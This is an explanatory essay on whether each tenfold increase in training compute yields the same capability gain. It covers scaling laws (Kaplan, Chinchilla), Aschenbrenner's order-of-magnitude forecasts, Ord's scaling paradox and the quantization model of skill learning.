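# Whether capability gains per order of magnitude of compute stay constant

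## What does it mean to say that each tenfold increase in compute buys the same gain?

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model. For about fifteen years, the developers of leading AI systems have kept multiplying the compute they use, and their models have become more capable. Some forecasters infer from this pattern, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in compute adds about as much capability as the one before. Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI rely on that rule.

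Growth in compute is usually measured in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold, and half of one is about threefold. The unit is useful because compute has grown so much. Training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

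Developers use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. In inference, the trained model answers or acts. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for inference each time someone uses the model.

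The measured gain from each tenfold increase in compute can depend on which compute a forecaster counts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on one pretrained base, and that 18 months of gains came from later training. A forecaster who counted only pretraining would see those gains without any increase in compute. "Training compute" usually means only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 by that measure, but probably used more in total when experiments are included.

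Better algorithms and cleaner data can also raise capability without more physical compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gained relative to a reference method. For example, if new methods reach the same capability with a third of the operations, they are three times as efficient. Using them with ten times the operations then increases effective compute thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. How fast efficiency grows is uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

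Effective compute depends on how capability is measured, as the forecasters at the AI Futures Project acknowledge, because the measure determines which models count as equally capable. The efficiency gain can also vary with scale. Ho cites an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Between those two points, physical compute grows thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude), while effective compute, the amount an LSTM would need to match the transformer, grows about 120-fold (2.1 orders of magnitude). The same results can therefore be described as a higher return on physical compute or as an unchanged return on effective compute, which grew faster.

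### The counting argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the rule its best-known form in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he published the series alongside the launch of an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His method, set out in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is to "count the OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

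He likens GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler, while granting that such comparisons are flawed. Between the two, he counts a 3,000- to 10,000-fold rise in physical compute and another one to two orders of magnitude from better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He thinks physical compute will very likely grow by two more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and that three is plausible if someone builds a cluster costing over $100 billion. He expects better algorithms to add about two. His best guess for the total is five, a hundred-thousandfold increase, within a range of three to six. Since that roughly matches the earlier increase, he expects a similar jump in capability, from high-schooler to the level of PhDs and other experts.

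He leaves out of the count what he calls "unhobbling", which means changes that bring out abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools. He considers these gains about as important as the others but hard to express in the same unit. This weakens the inference a little, because the move from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included a good deal of unhobbling. Compute and algorithms alone did not produce the capability gained over those years, and repeating that gain would require a similar amount of unhobbling.

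The argument rests on two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that five more orders of magnitude are feasible by 2027. Most of the chapter is about this claim, which depends on money, chips, algorithms and data. His forecast for physical compute has held up well. Epoch AI's current rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year comes to 2.8 over four years, near the top of what he thought plausible. The second claim is that the next five orders of magnitude will improve capabilities about as much as the last five did. This premise is unstated, and evidence about data centers can't establish it.

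Aschenbrenner writes that models get better predictably with each order of magnitude of compute, and supports this briefly in two endnotes. In one, he says that scaling laws, the fitted relations between compute and a model's prediction error, imply a consistent trend over more than 15 orders of magnitude. In the other, he says the same holds for practical skills, where "it's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph," and cites OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems improved smoothly over six orders of magnitude of compute.

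A straight line on a log-log graph represents a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a quantity by the same factor rather than adding the same amount. If a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20% to 10% over two tenfold increases, the line is straight, but the second increase removes half as many errors as the first. Such a line is good evidence that progress is predictable. Whether the gains are equal depends on what one plots.

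Others state the premise more openly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In its mid-2026 forecasting model, the AI Futures Project assumes that each order of magnitude of training compute adds a constant number of points on a capability index, a single score that Epoch AI infers from many benchmarks. Ryan Greenblatt applies the idea to AI that already matches top human researchers. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* he guesses that each order of magnitude would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession. He puts "huge error bars" on the last figure.

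Some forecasts based on compute don't need the premise. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much effective compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and when developers would have that much. A forecast of that type needs a threshold and a growth rate for effective compute, but it doesn't need an assumption about how capability changes before the threshold is reached.

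### Three curves

Put capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal, so that each step to the right is a tenfold increase. If the premise holds, the result is a straight line:

C = a + b · log₁₀(E)

Here C is capability, E is effective compute, a is a starting level and b is the gain per tenfold increase. Multiplying E by ten adds b, whatever E was. The curve could instead flatten, with each tenfold increase adding less than the last, or steepen, with each adding more. The table gives invented numbers for all three cases, with the gain from each tenfold increase in brackets.

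| Compute, relative to the start | Straight | Flattening | Steepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) |
| 100 | 120 (+10) | 118 (+8) | 122 (+12) |
| 1,000 | 130 (+10) | 124 (+6) | 136 (+14) |
| 10,000 | 140 (+10) | 128 (+4) | 152 (+16) |
| 100,000 | 150 (+10) | 130 (+2) | 170 (+18) |

After two tenfold increases in compute, the flattening and steepening curves are only four points apart, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. After five, they are 40 points apart. A forecaster who fits a line to a short stretch of data may therefore be unable to tell which curve the data belongs to, even though the curves differ most at the compute levels being forecast.

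The curve could plausibly flatten or steepen. Aschenbrenner writes that it could flatten because developers are running out of internet text, and he cites research that found that after about 16 repetitions of the same data, the benefit drops to almost nothing. He expects the labs to get around this but sees "a very real chance" that they won't. The curve against physical compute could steepen if developers switch to methods that make better use of large scale, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM.

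Even the straight line involves diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. In the table, the first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units of compute and the fifth takes 90,000. People in this debate use "constant returns" to mean a constant gain per tenfold increase in compute, even though the gain per operation shrinks fast.

### Per tenfold increase, per dollar, per year

Much of the disagreement about whether AI progress is slowing comes from people measuring different things. Some look at the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute, some at the gain per dollar, and others at the gain per year. Progress can be slowing by one of these measures while it speeds up by another.

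Suppose the straight line is correct, with each tenfold increase in compute adding ten points, and leave out software progress. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year and the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold, the rates Epoch AI reports. Cost grows more slowly than compute because chip performance per dollar has been improving by about 49% a year. The first run in this example costs $100 million.

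| Year | Compute | Cost of the run | Capability | Points gained per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.1 billion | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | $0.35 billion | 107 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | $1.2 billion | 114 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 125 | $4.3 billion | 121 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 625 | $15 billion | 128 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3,125 | $53 billion | 135 | 0.13 |

Capability rises by seven points every year, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. The gain per dollar falls 150-fold between the first year and the fifth, but the yearly gain stays constant because spending grows exponentially.

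The philosopher Toby Ord makes this the central point of Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He argues that AI progress is impressive relative to time but poor relative to the resources used. He adds that better algorithms don't change this, because they reduce the resources needed for every level of capability by some factor without changing how steeply those requirements rise. The transformer experiment is evidence against that claim, since its efficiency gain grew with scale, although the researchers ran it at no more than 10^18 operations, far below the size of a frontier training run. Ord also acknowledges that financial returns might scale much better than the technical measures, in which case the spending could still make sense.

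"Per dollar" can also refer to the price of using AI at a fixed level of capability, which Altman estimates falls about tenfold every 12 months. Customers who are satisfied with last year's capability therefore get far more use for their money each year, even though developers must spend far more for each further gain of the same size.

Yearly progress could also slow down even if each tenfold increase in compute still added ten points. If compute growth in the example dropped from fivefold to twofold a year, the annual gain would fall from seven points to three. Such a drop is plausible because compute spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points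 out that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend on total production, and that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner also calls this decade's scale-up a set of one-time gains and expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, so he thinks forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than calendar years.

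Faster progress is just as ambiguous. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This could be due to larger gains per tenfold increase in compute, faster growth in reinforcement learning and inference compute, or quicker progress in software.

### The answers in dispute

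Published views on the returns to each tenfold increase in compute range from shrinking to growing, and some people reject the question as posed. Ord's reading of the scaling laws supports shrinking returns, at least for prediction error, where the more recent "Chinchilla" study found that compute needs rise faster than a power law would imply. Altman and Aschenbrenner hold that returns are roughly constant. The case for growing returns rests mostly on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project reports strong disagreement about how far the time horizon will outpace exponential growth as effective compute rises, which leads to vastly different forecasts.

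In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which is needed to compare the sizes of two gains. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. For example, when Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If the points in the straight column of the table above are index points, and 100 corresponds to one-hour tasks, then 110 corresponds to four hours and 120 to sixteen. Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to the index, but the first adds three hours to the time horizon and the second adds twelve.

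If Lewis is right, Aschenbrenner can still say that a model with five more orders of magnitude of compute will be better than GPT-4, and anyone can still extrapolate a particular measure, such as hours of work. But the claim that the next jump in capability will be as big as the last one has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

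## How far does a model's prediction error fall with each tenfold increase?

Prediction error is a good first test of the premise because researchers have tracked it across as many as ten orders of magnitude of compute. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it always gave 50%, and 2.3 if it always gave 10%.

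No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "My sister lives in", and even a perfect predictor could only give each of them the right probability. That predictor's loss is the floor, and the rest of a real model's loss is the reducible loss.

### The two classic laws

The first law came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that total loss L fell as a power law in compute C, across eight orders of magnitude:

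L ∝ C^−0.050

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies total loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, cutting it by 11%. The formula has no floor, but the researchers knew the trend would have to level off. They calculated that the formula would contradict their own law for data at around 10^24 operations and a loss of about 1.7, though they thought the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the floor.

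The second law came from DeepMind two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 paper advised a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both about 3.2-fold. To test this they trained Chinchilla, which used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

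L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the estimated floor on the loss. The second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. Compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size (N) against training data (D). With the best split, the second and third terms shrink at the same rate, and their sum, the reducible loss, falls as C^−0.154. The 0.154 is (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28).

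Since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The table starts from a model with a reducible loss of 0.30. By this formula, training such a model takes about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Cut from the last tenfold increase | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | – | 1.99 |
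| 10 | 0.210 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.06 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.04 | 1.79 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap by the same proportion, so the absolute cut keeps shrinking. Returns are therefore diminishing when measured by the loss itself, but constant when measured by how many times the gap has halved. Halving the gap takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute, a figure that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also gives. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If the law applied to these models, each generation nearly halved the gap.

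### Why the two exponents can't be compared directly

The exponents 0.154 and 0.050 are not directly comparable, because the first applies to reducible loss and the second to total loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best model trained with 10^20 operations has a total loss of about 2.6, of which 0.9 is reducible. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, which lowers the total by about 10%, almost the same as the cut under the 2020 law. At 10^23 operations, 0.3 of a total loss of 2.0 is reducible, so the same 30% cut lowers the total by only 5%.

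The two laws therefore describe much the same data. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) report that a power law without a floor, fitted to the Chinchilla data, also has an exponent of about 0.05. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the two curves have similar slopes between roughly 10^18 and 10^22 operations but diverge strongly outside that range. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 operations, well above that range.

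The proportional cut also depends on the assumed floor, which nobody can observe. Ferbach and colleagues fitted the same set of training runs under different assumptions. With the floor near zero, the exponent was 0.048, a cut of about 10% per tenfold increase in compute. With a floor of about 1.05, the exponent was 0.074, a cut of 16%, but the gap between the error and the floor was much smaller. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that leaving out the floor makes researchers underestimate exponents dramatically.

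Estimates vary even when the fit includes a floor. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the original data and got a substantially different fit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on reducible loss, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute instead of 90. The textbook treatment *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

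### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord asks why people treat these laws as good news. He defines accuracy as one divided by total loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, because 1/0.050 is 20. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In the original graph, loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord notes that the powers in such relationships rarely exceed 3 in computer science, and that people would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this fast. He concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

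He thinks the Chinchilla results are, if anything, worse, because their curve bends on a log-log graph, where a power law would be straight. But the curve would bend this way even if every tenfold increase in compute removed exactly 30% of the reducible loss, because total loss flattens as it nears its floor of 1.69. The bend is therefore weak evidence that progress towards the floor is slowing.

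The millionfold figure is also weak because more compute can reduce only part of the loss. By the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could bring a model's total loss from 2.0 down to 1.0, while halving the reducible part takes 90 times the compute. Loss is also a logarithm. A model with a loss of 6 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 400 equally likely tokens, and at a loss of 3 the choice is among 20. So one could equally say that the millionfold increase cut the model's uncertainty 20-fold. Ord's conclusion partly holds after these corrections, because with an exponent of 0.154 the compute required still rises very steeply, as the 6.5th power of the improvement.

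A different reply is that loss is a poor guide to usefulness. Fogelson and colleagues point out that loss has a meaning in information theory but doesn't directly describe performance on any real task. The gap in loss between the leader and a developer with a tenth of its compute shrinks (0.09, then 0.06, then 0.04 in the table), but it may not seem smaller to customers. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor would be more meaningful than total loss, and that even a small reduction in it might be a significant improvement in quality. They compared loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in aggregate and doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. The value of a small reduction depends on what the model has learned, which the loss curve can't show.

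The essayist Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. He had explained why in November 2024, in the comments on *The importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib post about a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model Orion had fallen short of expectations. He wrote that returns to scale had diminished from the beginning and that developers were already using the power laws to design their models. In his view, the important question was whether something had gone wrong beyond that.

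He thought the rumors were too vague to tell. Training might have failed for technical reasons, or the new models might have used only about ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas earlier generations had increased compute by closer to a hundred times. The new models might also have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks. Of the possibilities he listed, a model that trained normally but missed its predicted loss would be the clearest evidence against the scaling laws.

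Gwern's definition is better for judging whether a trend has broken. It doesn't show whether each tenfold increase is worth as much as the last, because a model can match the predicted curve exactly while the absolute gains shrink.

### Do the laws hold at the largest scales?

The best public evidence that gains per tenfold increase in compute stay constant is still GPT-4. Ferbach and colleagues recount that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code. Ferbach's team extracted the data points from OpenAI's published graph and found that a single curve fits them almost perfectly over ten orders of magnitude. The curve's exponent is 0.120, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss (the part above the floor) by 24%. The next largest study in the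 team's survey of published scaling research used at most about an eighth of GPT-4's compute.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, gives more recent figures. It reports the loss of Magic's models on reasoning about math problems held out of training, in bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text differently. At 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, the loss was 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587. The average cut was 13% per tenfold increase, close to the 11% of the 2020 law, although the text and units differ. The last drop in loss was half as large as the one before. With four points, it's hard to know whether the curve is approaching a floor or the last run came out slightly worse by chance.

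Long extrapolations can be unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and tested it on larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The formula described the full dataset well but predicted the held-out runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. This is compatible with the GPT-4 result, because OpenAI was predicting loss from compute alone, for models it had presumably built in a consistent way, which is easier than predicting it for any combination of size and data.

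Ferbach and colleagues also suggest a single exponent may be too simple. The sum of two power laws fits their own runs, which reached about 10^21 operations, better than a single power law does. One has an exponent of about 0.21 and accounts for most of the early improvement, while the other has an exponent of about 0.03 and determines the long-run rate. The floor in this fit is only about 0.1, so nearly all of the remaining loss is reducible, but very slowly.

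The two-part law predicts about the same improvement from the next tenfold increase in compute as a single power law with a floor of 1.04, even though it sounds much gloomier. Extended to GPT-4's compute, a long way past the data, both fits imply that a further tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.11 or 0.12. Five orders of magnitude later, each tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.05 under the single law and about 0.08 under the two-part law, which flattens more slowly because its exponent is lower.

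### Do newer methods change the exponent?

Ord claims that better algorithms don't change how steeply compute needs rise, or equivalently, that they don't change the exponent. A higher exponent would mean that each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss.

For most recent improvements, the evidence supports him. Ferbach and colleagues compared five optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard one needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new one to reach the same loss, but the long-run exponent was 0.029 or 0.030 for all five. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made since 2017 in a modern transformer, and the exponent barely changed.

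The main exception is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, where the efficiency gain grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, an early transformer has about a 350-fold advantage over an LSTM, even with the less efficient split between model size and data that the 2020 law recommended. That number is uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and, as they note, researchers have tuned LSTMs far less. It is more certain that the gain grows with scale, which means that Ord's claim fails for at least one major change in architecture.

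Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that exponents have moved so little since then because they come from generic features of current models, such as how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities and how its layers average out one another's errors. They expect near-term gains to come from the coefficients, which depend on details of the data and architecture. They leave open the possibility that a different kind of model could have better exponents.

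A small increase in the exponent would greatly reduce the compute needed to lower loss. In the survey by Ferbach and colleagues, a better way of setting a model's initial parameters raised the exponent on total loss from 0.051 to 0.056. If that improvement held at every scale, halving total loss would take about 240,000 times as much compute, instead of about 800,000 times.

Better training data is the least certain case. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It says that a naive reading of its result would credit most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 to better data. Gundlach and colleagues, who didn't test datasets themselves, cite earlier research in which careful selection of training examples made loss fall exponentially with the amount of data, which is faster than any power law. They add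 that most of the older web datasets in one large comparison differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, so in practice the choice of data has so far looked more like a shift of the curve than a change in its slope.

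## Are the skills learned at larger scale rarer, harder or more valuable?

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by less than the one before. Returns could nevertheless stay constant or grow if what a model learns later is more valuable than what it learned earlier. If what it learns later is mostly trivia, returns could be shrinking even faster than the reductions in loss.

### The quantization model

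In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an account of what models learn as the loss falls. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A unit can be an ability, such as continuing a numbered list, or a single fact, and "skill" here means either. They also assume that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

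To derive the loss curve, rank the skills from most to least used and call the rank k. The share of predictions that depend on skill k is

p(k) ∝ k^−(1+α)

where α is a positive number. If α is 0.34, the tenth skill comes up about 22 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 480 times less often.

Suppose that each prediction depends on only one skill, and that the average loss on it is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of a wherever those skills apply and b everywhere else. Its average loss is

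L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in square brackets is the share of predictions that depend on skills the model hasn't learned. Adding up the tail of a power law gives another power law, with an exponent smaller by one, so this sum shrinks in proportion to n^−α. Therefore

L(n) − a ∝ n^−α

Since a is the loss of a model that has learned everything, the left side is the reducible loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so reducible loss is a power law in parameters with exponent α. The curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

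### Counting skills and weighting them

Under the Chinchilla advice, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of parameters by 3.2, and so also the number of skills. The Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.34, so reducible loss falls to 3.2^−0.34, or about 68%, of its previous value. The table starts from a model with 1,000 skills and sets its reducible loss to 1.

| Compute, relative to the start | Skills learned | New skills | Reducible loss | Cut from the last tenfold increase |
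|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 3,200 | 2,200 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,800 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 22,000 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Returns grow if skills are simply counted, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about three times as many skills as the one before. Returns shrink if skills are weighted by how often they come up in text, because a typical new skill lowers the loss only about a fifth as much as one from the previous tenfold increase. Neither measure is obviously right, since counting treats a museum's founding date as equal to English grammar, and weighting by frequency ranks comma placement above tumor diagnosis.

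For returns to stay constant in this example, each use of a newly learned skill would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as each use of the skills learned one step earlier, because the frequency-weighted gain falls to 68% of its previous size at each step. Over five orders of magnitude, the value per use would have to rise about sevenfold. If it rose faster, returns would grow. A smaller exponent would lower the required rise. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models, and at that value a rise of 10% per step would be enough.

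These calculations assume that the training text contains enough examples of every skill. If instead a model must see each skill some minimum number of times, and data also grows 3.2-fold per step, the number of skills it can learn rises only 2.4-fold. Repeating the text wouldn't help, because further passes don't create new rare skills (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

### Does learning come in pieces?

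Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, once they had enough parameters or data, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most predictions rely on many skills at once, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

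Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found stronger evidence for discrete learning. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then leveled off again. The drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly as a power law. The researchers could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from these learning times alone.

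They fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token. This method finds the token's largest drop but can miss smaller ones, so some of the learning could still be gradual. They also counted tokens, each of which is one use of a skill, so the number of newly learned tokens can fall while the number of distinct skills behind them keeps growing, as in the table above.

The quantization model also predicts that if reducible loss falls with parameters as N^−0.34, it should fall with data as D^−0.25, since 0.34/1.34 is 0.25. The Chinchilla fit gave D^−0.28, which is close. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model is accurate for parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model so that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

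The model also treats skills as independent, which is a bigger problem for judging their value. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the model for largely ignoring how skills build on one another and combine. With 3.2 times as many skills, there are about ten times as many possible pairs. Most pairs are useless, but some skills, such as statistics and medicine, are worth more together than separately.

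Developers can also change how rare a skill is. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws to the ever rarer features in natural data rather than to neural networks. If that's right, changing the data changes what a model learns next. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text containing tokens that models learn at a chosen stage of training, and the loss fell 11% faster. A developer could similarly add more proofs or working code so that a model learns those skills earlier.

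### Rare, hard and valuable

In the quantization model, the last skills learned are the rarest by definition, but they need not be hard or valuable. The year a small-town sports club began is rare in text, but it's a single number that is easy to repeat, and hardly anyone needs it. Long multiplication is common in text and hard for a model that must give the answer immediately, yet calculators make the ability almost worthless. Grammatical English is very valuable, but it's neither rare nor hard for a language model, because nearly every sentence provides practice.

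In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that questions about rare facts need not be hard. Language models did worst on factual questions that few training documents covered, but people who had the background text in front of them did best on those questions. The researchers suspect that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and that the articles about them are shorter.

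### The case that the last bits are worth most

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argues that "the last bits are deepest". A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. So most of the reduction in loss comes before the model can write a sensible sentence.

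After that, important abilities barely affect the loss. For example, in a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things, a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word. That is less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence, though any reader would notice the mistake. Fixing even rarer errors, such as describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

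Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. He argues that this gap contained everything the models were missing, including logic, causality and an understanding of other people's motives. He draws an analogy to people, most of whom handle everyday actions about equally well, though one bad decision out of millions can put someone in jail. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it solves a hard problem.

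These examples show that a small reduction in loss can reflect an important ability, but not that it usually does. A model could get the same reduction by memorizing the names of minor railway stations. Gwern raised this doubt himself, writing that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to think abstractly, but he thought GPT-3's success had largely answered it. Later models reason far better, but much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so the improvement is weak evidence about the value of lower prediction error.

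### The case that they are mostly obscure facts

Larger models learn more obscure facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the papers existed. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. The researchers call this "coverage expansion, not uniform improvement".

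By their fitted formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to recall a topic equally well if the topic has a tenth as many publications. The largest model they tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, or 30 times as many. If parameters grow as the square root of compute, that would require around 900 times the compute.

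Other tests also show large gains on obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure questions that have more than one verified answer. As Qwen3.5 models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the share of questions for which they gave every verified answer rose from 1.7% to 32%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters.

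The apparently constant returns in Li's result partly reflect the design of the test. Each tier has 200 questions, even though there are far more obscure facts than famous ones. Mastering one more tier therefore adds about the same number of points, however many more facts the model had to learn.

Many of these facts are worth little to users because a model can look them up. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well from memory, and found that retrieving relevant documents was more promising. Memory matters more when nobody would know what to search for, as with a rare disease that explains a patient's odd symptoms.

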